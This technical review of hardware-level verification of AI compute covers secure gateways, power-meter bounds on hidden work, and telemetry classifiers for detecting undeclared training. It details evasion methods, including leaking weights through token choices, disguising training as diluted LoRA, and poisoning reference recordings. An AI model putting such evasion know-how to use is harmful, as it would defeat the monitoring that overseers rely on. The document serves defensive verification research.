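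Copper cables are even harder to tap, because either the tap has to read the electrical signal and resend it, which adds delay, or the manufacturer has to build a monitoring connection into its switches. Cankaya expects that either approach would need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. The internal links of an NVL72 rack are copper, so unless a manufacturer cooperates, taps can't monitor the traffic on them, and neither can network cards.

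Taps that record traffic at up to 400 Gb/s are already on sale, and stock exchanges use them to monitor trading. Cankaya's analysis of their use in AI data centres does not include a prototype. Supply could also slow a large deployment, because monitoring 100 million H100-equivalents would take about 390,000 optical switches and manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023.

### A gateway for everything that leaves

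*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only what enters and leaves the data centre, not the traffic between chips. An operator could still train a hidden model but would struggle to get the model or its answers out without leaving evidence.

Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every connection to the outside world. It would handle an outgoing packet as follows:

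1. It replaces header fields that the sender could choose freely with random values. The operator and the verifier generate these values together, so neither can use them to send a message.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. Optical splitters let each party check the output of the other's equipment.

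The first step matters because a sender can transmit one bit with each connection by choosing between port numbers 5000 and 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, this would add up to about 10 megabytes a day, even if the contents of every packet were harmless.

The verifier could later choose some hashes and require the operator to supply the original prompts and answers to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and check that it produced the same data. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The operator would have to keep the original data, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's records from 100,000 GPUs would need only about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, even with very inefficient storage.

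The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. Re-execution has to allow for small differences in rounding, so the operator could occasionally choose a different word to carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel can carry about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the 140-gigabyte model from the training example in about eight hours.

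This worst case assumes that every GPU is serving users and the operator controls all the answers. Cankaya and colleagues propose closing the channel by making inference exactly reproducible, and cite recent software from DeepSeek that does this with little reported loss of speed. Until operators adopt such methods, the gateway would be better at detecting crude attempts to export results than at preventing a patient operator from leaking a model.

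The gateway would also be useless if the operator could get data out another way. Radio signals from the machines are a minor concern, because the fastest method in Cankaya's survey sends about 1,000 bits a second over 3 metres. At that rate, sending the same model would take 35 years. A hidden cable or a smuggled hard drive would be much faster, so the site would also need physical searches.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway and simulated it in software, but have not built it. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while they estimate about 320 gigabits a second for a 100,000-GPU site, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, which suggests the speed is achievable. The simulation cannot show how often the complete system would raise false alarms or miss a hidden transfer.

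### Keeping logged traffic confidential

Network logs could expose far more than power readings could. A full recording of a server's network traffic while it loads a model would contain all the model's weights, and a tap at the edge of the data centre could record users' private conversations.

The interlock would analyse the data inside the secure enclosure and release only a signed statement that the work complied with the rules. The taps and the gateway would mostly send hashes, leaving the original data with the operator, but for sampled traffic between chips the tap may have to store the numbers themselves.

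Hashes of chatbot answers can be vulnerable to the same guessing attack as hashes of power readings. Chatbots often send answers one token at a time, and a typical model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. If the data sent with each token were predictable, a verifier could recover the answer token by token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, assuming only 1,000 tokens are likely at each point. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

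The operator also needs to know that the verifier's equipment sends only the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing cable would give the operator a copy of every message to check against its own data. A malicious tap might still leak information by changing the order or timing of correct hashes, so the equipment would have to send them in a fixed order and at regular intervals.

When the verifier questions a hash, the original data has to be sent to a facility for checking. That facility would handle prompts, weights and training data, and both sides would have to trust it to reveal nothing beyond the agreed result. Baker and colleagues say that building small computing clusters that both parties can physically secure is one of the challenges still to be solved.

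## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out in theory

A power meter reveals less confidential information than a network tap, but it also gives the verifier much less evidence. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work an operator could run on one chip while keeping its energy use within what the declared work might plausibly need. For NVIDIA's A100, the meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. In laboratory runs, they hid 0.41 times that amount.

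The calculation takes for granted an accurate meter that nobody has tampered with and declared work that really ran.

### Why one energy total fits many workloads

The power a chip draws at any moment is the sum of two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

Here r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead power, which the chip draws whether or not it is calculating. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A chip that performs a trillion operations a second at one picojoule each uses one watt for those operations.

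Suppose the meter shows 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each, or 400 trillion at 0.5 picojoules each, and the meter reading would be the same.

Predicting power from a known workload is much easier. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) predicts the average power of AI workloads on an A100 with an average error of 8%. But it requires the sizes of the calculations, the number format, the clock speed and the voltage, which a meter cannot supply.

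### What changes the energy per operation

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Kimpson and colleagues combine the four influences on energy per operation named earlier into one formula:

r ≈ κ × α × C × V²

- The number format sets κ. Calculations with longer numbers use more circuitry. On the A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers took about 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers.
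- The values being multiplied set α, the share of the circuits that switch. Multiplying zeros switches very few. Changing only the values altered the energy by a factor of 1.88.
- The location of the data affects C, the electrical load that each operation has to charge. Fetching data from the main memory costs more than reusing data already held in the processor.
- V is the supply voltage. Because the formula squares it, a 10% rise in voltage increases the energy per operation by 21%.

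Other researchers have also found that a calculation's power draw depends on the values it uses. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that Bhalachandra and colleagues measured 67% more power on an A100 when a matrix calculation used random values instead of fixed ones. Gregersen and colleagues found that power changed by nearly 40% in a similar test.

How much data location affects energy use depends on the calculation. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, it changed the energy by only 4%, because their calculation reused each piece of data many times. They expect a larger effect in work that spends more time fetching data. Lee and colleagues measured 197 watts for one matrix calculation and 236 watts for another that took a similar time but reused stored data to a different degree.

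### Two limits on hidden work

The verifier should raise an alarm only if the chip used more energy than an honest operator could have used for the declared work. A dishonest operator can exploit this by running the declared work with as little energy as possible, keeping overhead low, and using the energy saved for hidden work.

For 16-bit declared work on the A100, the verifier has to allow up to 2.19 picojoules per operation, but the operator may be able to do the work for 1.10. That saves 1.09 picojoules. A hidden operation can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation provides cover for about 2.14 hidden ones. This ratio is the slope, s:

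s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

Uncertainty about the overhead provides some cover even when there is no declared work. The A100's overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations a second, hidden operations would take about 159 watts at 0.51 picojoules each. The overhead therefore adds a fixed term, b:

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

The energy limit also depends on the utilisation, h, which is the declared work as a share of the most the chip could do in the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work against the same maximum, so one "machine" of hidden work is as many operations as the chip could perform at its 16-bit peak over the whole period. In these units:

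energy limit = s × h + b

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h. The operator can fit more operations into that time by using a faster number format. The A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate, so the capacity ratio, γ, is 2:

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

The bound, β, is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit. At 10% utilisation, the operator has only enough spare energy for 0.47 machines of hidden work, though it has time for more. At 50%, it has enough energy for 1.33 machines but only enough time for 1.0. At full utilisation, it has no time left for hidden work, so β is zero.

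Since the operator chooses the utilisation, the verifier has to plan for the worst case, where the two limits are equal:

h* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ) ≈ 0.42

β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ) ≈ 1.16

A calculation in watts gives the same result. At 42% utilisation, the chip performs an average of 131 trillion declared operations a second. The most and least power these operations could take differ by 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of uncertain overhead gives 184 watts, enough to power 361 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. Over a 30-day month, the hidden operations would equal about 35 days of 16-bit work at full speed.

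### Where the A100 figures come from

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy figures by repeatedly multiplying 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. The matrix size determines the number of operations in each multiplication, about 17.2 billion, so they did not need the chip to count them.

The tests covered 60 combinations of five number formats, two arrangements of the data in memory and six sets of values. The values ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard pattern designed to flip every bit at each step. Across all formats, each operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules. The bound uses only the 16-bit results, on the assumption that the verifier can confirm the declared number format. Without that check, the operator could exploit a far wider range of energy use per operation.

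The overhead in the formula comes from measurements of the chip in five idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and as much as 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Lowering the first figure by 5% and raising the second by 5%, to allow for measurement error, gave a range 41.2 watts wide, which is the overhead used.

To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran the same 16-bit job at the start of each ten-second period and then added varying amounts of other work. They calculated the energy per extra operation from the rise in total energy. This is more accurate than dividing total energy by total operations, which would attribute some of the chip's idle power to the hidden work. Each 8-bit operation used 0.53 picojoules, and the bound is calculated with 0.51, the lower end of the statistical margin.

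These hidden operations multiplied zeros, so they produced nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues chose them because they wanted the bound to hold even for the operations that use the least energy on the chip. They also used NVIDIA's published peak rates, although their own programs ran more slowly. Using the measured speeds would lower the capacity ratio to 1.25 and the bound to 0.91.

Newer chips may let the operator hide more computation. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found that NVIDIA's B200 runs 4-bit calculations about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. A capacity ratio of 4 would raise the bound to 1.56 if the other A100 figures stayed the same. But the B200's energy use will differ from the A100's, so its bound could be higher or lower than 1.56.

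### Hiding work behind a matching energy total

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the operator can achieve the cheapest declared work, the lowest overhead and the cheapest hidden work all at once. A real chip may not be able to do this. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried to hide work on another A100, using pairs of ten-second runs:

1. In the honest run, the chip did a fixed amount of 16-bit work on values that used a lot of energy, then sat idle.
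2. In the cheating run, it did the same amount of 16-bit work on cheap values and spent the energy it saved on hidden 8-bit work.
3. They accepted the cheating run as hidden if its energy stayed below the average for the honest runs plus three standard deviations.

| Declared utilisation | Hidden work in the accepted run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 machines |
| 15% | 0.29 machines |
| 21.6% | 0.41 machines |

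At 10% utilisation, the two kinds of run used 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of less than 1%, even though one included about 35,000 extra matrix multiplications. In the largest success, at 21.6% utilisation, the cheating run that used the most energy passed by a margin of only 0.86% of the honest average.

At that utilisation, the formula allows 0.72 machines of hidden work. The experiment hid less, partly because the honest run used 1.84 picojoules per operation instead of 2.19, which left less energy for hidden work. Above about 24% utilisation, the cheating run no longer fitted into ten seconds. The most that an operator could hide on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines, and a more skilled programmer might hide more than 0.41.

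### What the verifier gains from knowing more

The verifier can lower the bound by narrowing the range of energy that a given computation might use. The table below shows how additional information or assumptions change the bound. Each row keeps the conditions above it, except the row in which the clock speed is unknown.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound in machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
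| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | Measured energy costs and published peak rates; assumes that the format check works |
| Re-execution as well, but the clock speed is unknown | About 1 | Assumed effect of voltage |
| Re-execution with the clock speed and data location known | 0.34 | Assumed difference between the two sides' hardware; no deployable way to observe the clock |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the model layers tested | 0.071 | Measured for two set-ups; assumed for other hidden work |
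| The chip was working throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 | Measured overhead; assumed state of the chip |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure the energy cost of the declared work on its own hardware, so it only needs to allow for differences between its chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which reduces the bound to 0.34. Their repeat measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32, but they did not test other chip models. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be 0.54.

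The next step replaces the multiplication of zeros with useful work. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text using mostly 8-bit calculations. Each operation used 2.54 picojoules in one set-up and 3.21 in another. Using 2.53, the lower end of the margin for the more efficient set-up, raises the energy per hidden operation about fivefold and reduces the bound to 0.071. At 2.54 picojoules per operation, the energy that was enough for 0.41 machines of hidden work in the matched runs would have been enough for only about 0.09.

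This result is encouraging, but an operator could look for a useful calculation that uses less energy. Kimpson and colleagues present the figure as a case study and do not claim that all useful work needs at least this much.

The last step recognises that a chip running declared and hidden work is never cold. With the work's data in memory, the lowest overhead measured was 73.4 watts, which narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could halve the bound to 0.030.

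A bound of 0.059 would still allow about 1.8 days of 16-bit operations at peak speed in a 30-day month. At the 50% utilisation common in large training runs, that is about 3.5 days of ordinary work.

### If the hidden work must be training

A verifier concerned only with training could assume that hidden operations use 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues argue that someone secretly training a leading model would almost certainly use them, because 8-bit integers are not viable for training one. Each hidden operation would then use at least 0.76 picojoules, and the capacity ratio would fall to 1. The bound would be 0.66 without re-execution and 0.23 with it, again provided that the verifier knew the clock speed.

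This assumption does not suit a rule that also limits inference, because inference can use much shorter numbers. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran two language models with 4-bit weights, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 8–9%. The assumption also cannot be combined with the penalty from the Pythia tests, because both replace the same figure in the formula.

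### Why the clock and voltage matter

Clock speed does not appear in the formula for energy per operation because a faster clock increases switching and completed operations in the same proportion. It still affects the energy indirectly, because the chip needs a higher voltage to run faster. An operator can therefore save energy on the declared work by slowing the clock and lowering the voltage, although the work then takes longer.

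*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that GPU users can choose the clock speed but cannot set the voltage directly. By default, the chip runs as fast as its power and temperature limits allow, which is often not the most efficient speed. *GreenLLM* (2025) measured the energy needed to process prompts and found it was lowest at around 0.9–1.0 gigahertz and rose again at much lower speeds.

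This gives the operator a way to defeat re-execution. Suppose the declared work uses 2.19 picojoules per operation at the verifier's clock speed. If changing the voltage can cut that energy by a factor of 1.5, the operator might do the same work at 1.46 picojoules per operation. The difference of 0.73 picojoules is nearly 15 times the hardware gap that Kimpson and colleagues assume, and it returns the bound to about 1.

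The factor of 1.5 is an estimate based on a typical supply of about 1 volt that can vary by roughly 10% in either direction. Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the factor because the computing service they used did not let them fix the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz in the main tests. A wider range of clock speeds might also let hidden work use less power and raise the bound above 1.16. The factor should be measurable, since Lee and colleagues measured the power of an A100 at speeds from 510 to 1,410 megahertz.

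There are three possible ways to find out or control the clock speed:

- The chip could report its clock speed in a signed statement, but the verifier would have to trust the chip.
- The data centre could fix the clock as a matter of policy, which the verifier would then need to enforce.
- An antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio waves that the circuits emit at their switching frequency. The verifier could then look up the corresponding voltage for that model of chip.

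None of these is ready for use. The antenna fits best with an independent power meter, because it would not rely on trustworthy readings from the operator's hardware. But it would have to distinguish one chip's signal from those of neighbouring chips, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test it.

### From one chip to a data centre

All the energy measurements come from A100s in one computing cluster. The formula should apply to other chips, but each type would need its own measurements.

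Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, although the verifier in their analysis would use an external meter. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found in *Part-time Power Measurements* that the built-in power readings on A100s and H100s cover only 25% of a program's running time. It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gap. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same calculation continuously for about 1.5 seconds in each test, which should have reduced the effect.

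External meters can be very accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a meter, connected to a server with four H100s, whose error is 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range. Uncertain overhead from the power supply, and perhaps the cooling, is a bigger problem because each additional 16 watts per chip would raise b by about 0.1.

The analysis uses only total energy and ignores how power changes over time. Real chips cannot change their power draw arbitrarily fast, so a verifier that modelled these limits might rule out more hidden work. Identifying the type of work from changes in power is a separate problem.

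Kimpson and colleagues do not have a bound for a whole data centre, which is difficult to derive because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the chips. Suppose the operator has two A100s, each with its own meter, and enough declared work to fill one of them. If it splits the work evenly, the formula allows 1.0 machine of hidden work on each chip. Putting all the declared work on one chip leaves no time on that chip for hidden work, and the formula allows only 0.26 machines of hidden work on the idle one.

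If a single meter covers both chips, concentrating the declared work on one chip no longer helps the verifier. The energy saved on the busy chip can offset the energy used by hidden work on the idle one, which could run 8-bit operations at full speed and do 2.0 machines' worth of work. Real jobs rarely fill a chip so completely, and a data centre may have thousands of chips that use different number formats and share cooling.

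## Laboratory tests of recognising training from power and telemetry

The way a GPU's power rises and falls can indicate what kind of work it did much better than its total energy use can. Three studies from 2026 tested this on real GPUs. In June, Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from the GPU's own telemetry. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp tried to do so with a current probe clamped around the supply cable. In November, Kimpson used the same kind of probe to check whether a GPU was running only its declared work.

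The studies follow two approaches that Scher and Thiergart had described:

- A classifier learns from labelled examples of training and of other work, then estimates which of them a new recording resembles. The verifier can collect the examples on its own chips.
- A signature check learns only from recordings of the declared work on the operator's chips. It flags anything that departs from those recordings, whether or not it is training.

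Scher and Thiergart expected a state could probably fool a classifier, because the state's software, models and even chips might differ from the verifier's examples. They thought recordings from the monitored data centre would make classification easier, but did not know how stable those recordings would be over time. Kimpson found no earlier experiment on a signature check that used signals from outside the chip.

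### How the experiments worked

| | Telemetry classifier (June) | Current classifier (September) | Signature check (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs | One H200 | One H200 |
| Sensor | Nine readings from each GPU, once a second | Outside current probe, about 10 million samples a second | Outside current probe, about 200,000 samples a second |
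| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds each | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| AI models | Up to 70 billion weights for training and 671 billion for inference | 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights | One language model with 168 million weights |

The nine telemetry readings cover power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory are, and how much data moves in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. None of them contains weights or training data. More detailed readings are available, but Rahman and Tajdari point to a method that relies on a profiler, a tool for analysing programs, and makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

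Of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, scientific simulations and idle GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari divided each run into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 figures for each window, such as the average power and how regularly the power pattern repeated. They used a random forest, a set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the figures to reach an answer. The forest's result is the most common answer among the trees.

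Gargiulo and Kulp also used random forests, one to separate AI from other computing and a second to separate training from inference. Their probe responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure a steady draw or the total energy needed for Kimpson and colleagues' bound on hidden work. The 30 figures they calculated from each recording do not depend on the overall size of the signal and mostly describe how it divides between slow and fast variations.

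### Recognising training without a disguise

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly across all nine GPU models. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. These figures include disguised runs, but the classifier had learned from other runs of the same workloads, so they show how well it recognises familiar kinds of work.

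The false-alarm rate would be a problem for continuous monitoring. A GPU running only permitted work would produce 2,880 half-minute windows a day, and the classifier would flag about 88 of them. The verifier could lower this number by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company worried about annoying its customers.

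A simpler test, based on the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte it fetches from memory, would not work. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 set-ups that did no training fell within the range typical of training. Their classifier therefore needs to follow changes over time, but only briefly, because accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows as with 30-second ones.

The classifier also worked on GPU models missing from its examples. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine and above 99% on the B200. Classifiers fitted to a single GPU model were much less accurate, and some fitted to a consumer card scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. A verifier may therefore not need recordings from the operator's exact chip model if it has recordings from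 a good range of others.

All these results depend on genuine readings and on a classifier that nobody has swapped for one that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari did not build or test protections against such tampering, so their accuracy figures do not show how accurate classification would be if an operator forged the telemetry. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look instead for timing and memory signals that could still be useful when the verifier cannot trust the GPU or its host machine.

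Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe, which does not depend on the GPU's own readings, to classify recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always choosing the most common class would have given 55%. They tested the classifier on models that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed just by memorising how each model behaves.

This works partly because training includes an optimiser update, which inference lacks. During the update, while the GPU moves weights and gradients in and out of memory, the current briefly becomes quieter and its slower variations make up a larger share of the signal.

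Detecting these differences does not require an especially fast sensor. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the stages of training differed most clearly below 200. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%. At that rate and two bytes per sample, the probe would produce 6.6 gigabytes a day, about a fifth as much as Kimpson's.

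The recorded jobs were simpler than those in a real data centre. Each job ran in a continuous loop, and the inference recordings covered only prefill (processing prompts), not decode (generating answers). Rahman and Tajdari did include ordinary text generation, but not a system serving many users at once, which is probably the most common work a verifier would have to distinguish from training.

### Training disguised as other work

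In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to disguise training, tested them on the current classifier, then refitted the classifier with examples of them added to its data. This produced 20 families of evasion strategy. Some changed how heavily the training used the chip or its memory, while others imitated different kinds of computing, mixed training with inference or spread the training across several GPUs. In the last round, the evader could examine the inner workings of the previous classifier, known as white-box access.

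New disguise strategies often evaded the classifier at first. The original classifier's detection rate ranged from 6% to 96% across the first round's strategies and from 0% to 91% across the second round's. Once the classifier had examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy every time.

A verifier cannot expect to have examples of everything an operator might try. Rahman and Tajdari therefore left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier to the rest, and measured how often it detected the missing family. The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without white-box access, and 92.2% for all 20. The rate was below 90% for five families, and lowest, at about 43%, for a white-box strategy that combined LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, with a large amount of inference.

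The averages weight every family equally, but an operator could choose whichever strategy worked best, so the 43% figure is more relevant to a determined opponent. Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. However, Gargiulo and Kulp also had the most trouble with a mixture of LoRA and inference, which they had not designed to exploit a stolen classifier.

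A long training run would give the verifier many chances to detect it. If each window had an independent 43% chance of detection, checking ten windows would catch more than 99% of runs. But with a 3.06% false-alarm rate, ten independent windows of permitted work would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Windows from the same run also tend to look alike, so a disguise that works in one may well work in the next.

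Gargiulo and Kulp tried four strategies on all 17 of their models, which produced the 680 disguised recordings. They too left each strategy out of the classifier's examples before testing it. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training disguised with three of the strategies. For the fourth, diluted LoRA, it detected 48–88%, a statistical range that reflects differences between the models. When the classifier had examples of diluted LoRA from some models, it detected 86–100% on others, so an unfamiliar strategy reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

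The classifier's figures describe the whole five-second recording, so LoRA's brief optimiser update hardly affects them. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to search for the update directly:

1. Find the deepest brief dip in the current.
2. Check that slow variations dominate the signal during the dip. Dips caused by an idle GPU contain more high-frequency noise.
3. If the dip is deep enough and passes this check, change the label from inference to training.

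The rule raised detection of diluted LoRA to 98–100%. On recordings not used to set its threshold, it added 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, which would mean about 430 extra false alarms a day for a GPU monitored continuously in five-second recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after studying this strategy, so its success does not show how well it would work against an operator who knew about the rule.

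Rahman and Tajdari got better results for training spread over several GPUs. They detected at least 99.6% of it in all four multi-GPU families, even when the examples excluded the family being tested. They think data exchange between GPUs provides extra clues. This is encouraging because the largest training runs need thousands of GPUs, but none of the tests went beyond one server. The disguises also relied on PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI, so the tests did not cover an operator that writes its own low-level GPU programs and can control the chip's behaviour more precisely.

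### What a disguise costs the operator

Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp compared disguised training with ordinary fine-tuning on four models and found that disguising it reduced throughput by 28% to 69%. A job that normally takes 30 days would take 42 to 98 days. To finish on time, the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPUs, even if the work divided perfectly among them.

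Diluted LoRA, the hardest strategy to detect, carried a penalty of 34% on one model and 62–69% on the other three. LoRA is also better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one, a limitation these figures leave out. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest researchers should look for strategies that allow full training and are still hard to detect.

It is uncertain how much these costs would deter a state. Scher and Thiergart give a 20% increase in cost as an example of what a state could afford to pay to mislead a monitor. Tripling the cost of a leading training run would be much harder to afford, although a state might accept a threefold increase for a small but valuable job. A better-designed disguise might also cost less than the four tested.

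Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can spread out the extra energy that training uses but cannot eliminate it. This helps a verifier most if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed, because otherwise the extra energy could have come from more inference.

A disguise can also leave traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall for 49 runs on a desktop computer. For undisguised work, each extra watt that the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, which suggests that the GPU's readings were reasonably accurate. Some disguises also made the CPU work hard, and the rest of the computer then drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific work. A meter on the whole server would measure this extra power, which the GPU's telemetry did not include.

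### Checking for departures from declared work

Kimpson's signature check does not need examples of training. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of the declared work, which consisted of decode, prefill and idle time. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the recordings into groups at random. An unusual recording ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, and receives a higher anomaly score.

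Kimpson used separate recordings of decode and idle to set an alarm threshold that 95% of their five-second windows scored below. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm only if at least three of the last five were above the threshold, which made a single odd window less likely to cause a false alarm.

Kimpson tested five kinds of evasion, including running training alongside inference, alternating the two and changing the timing of the training. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows for each kind. These results came from recordings available while Kimpson was developing the method.

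For a more realistic test, Kimpson ran the monitor continuously over recordings from a separate day. The recordings contained 188 complete training episodes, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes and alternated with inference. The monitor detected all 188, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them started. For episodes that triggered a new alarm, the median delay after the first training step was 3.0 seconds.

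The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. The remaining 28.5 minutes were decode. They produced no false alarms, but that is too short a period to give a reliable rate, and the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour at the 95% confidence level. The test day included no declared prefill.

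At a site with 100,000 GPUs, one false alarm per GPU every 8.35 hours would mean about 287,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is too little data to estimate the actual rate, so a verifier would need recordings from many more hours of normal service before it could plan how many inspectors to employ.

The gap between declared and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that looked most like declared work had a lowest score of 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random selections of the recordings, it rose as high as 0.641, which left a margin of only 0.017. The evasion strategies in this study were not designed to defeat the detector, and they did not include diluted LoRA. An operator that deliberately imitated the declared work might close the gap.

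The declared work also changed from day to day. When Kimpson used about four minutes of decode from a single day as the only reference, the check flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. With the main reference, which covered several days, the check flagged only 0.6% of decode windows on the test day. Idle time was less consistent, with 9% of windows flagged on one day and 0.1% on the day before. A verifier should therefore collect its recordings over several days.

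### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check can fail if the recordings leave out some of the declared work or include hidden work. Kimpson calls a failure "loud" if it causes alarms on declared work, because the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a "silent" failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work.

The kind of failure depends on the two sets of recordings in the reference. One set defines normal work, and the other determines the alarm threshold. The table shows what happened when Kimpson changed them.

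| Recordings that define normal work | Recordings that set the threshold | Threshold | Result for the 188 hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | 0.629 | All detected | One |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 164 began with the alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode and idle | 0.786 | All missed | None |

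The second row could result from an honest mistake. If inspectors forget to record an idle GPU, idleness looks abnormal and sets off the alarm every time. The monitor is then useless, but it would be obvious that it wasn't working.

In the third row, the inspectors use idle recordings to set the threshold but not to define normal work, so idle time again gets high abnormality scores. Because 95% of the windows in the threshold set must fall below the threshold, these scores push it above those for hidden training, and the monitor detects no hidden training. On declared work, this monitor raises even fewer alarms than the one with the complete reference.

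An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the inspectors make their recordings. The 18 stretches of training that Kimpson added to the threshold set made up 5% of it, which was enough to cause this failure because the method allows 5% of that set to score above the threshold. Training in the other set instead makes the monitor treat similar training as normal. When training made up 7% of that set, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but all of a LoRA run.

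Kimpson's check used openly run training as a positive control, which is known training that should set off the alarm. The check exposed the faulty monitor in the third row of the table but not the one with the 18 added stretches, because openly run training differs more from declared work than hidden training does.

Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might. This brings back part of the problem the signature check was meant to avoid. The verifier can fit the monitor without examples of disguised training but needs realistic ones to test it, and may not think of the disguise the operator uses.

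The other protection is to make sure that the recordings are genuine. The inspectors would have to prevent the operator from running anything else during the recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home country, so that they could review the code without passing on secrets. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the warhead used to make the template is genuine.

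### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means the GPU probably ran something undeclared, which may not have been training. In Kimpson's tests, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the GPU did undeclared non-AI work. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all received similar scores, so a higher score is not stronger evidence of training.

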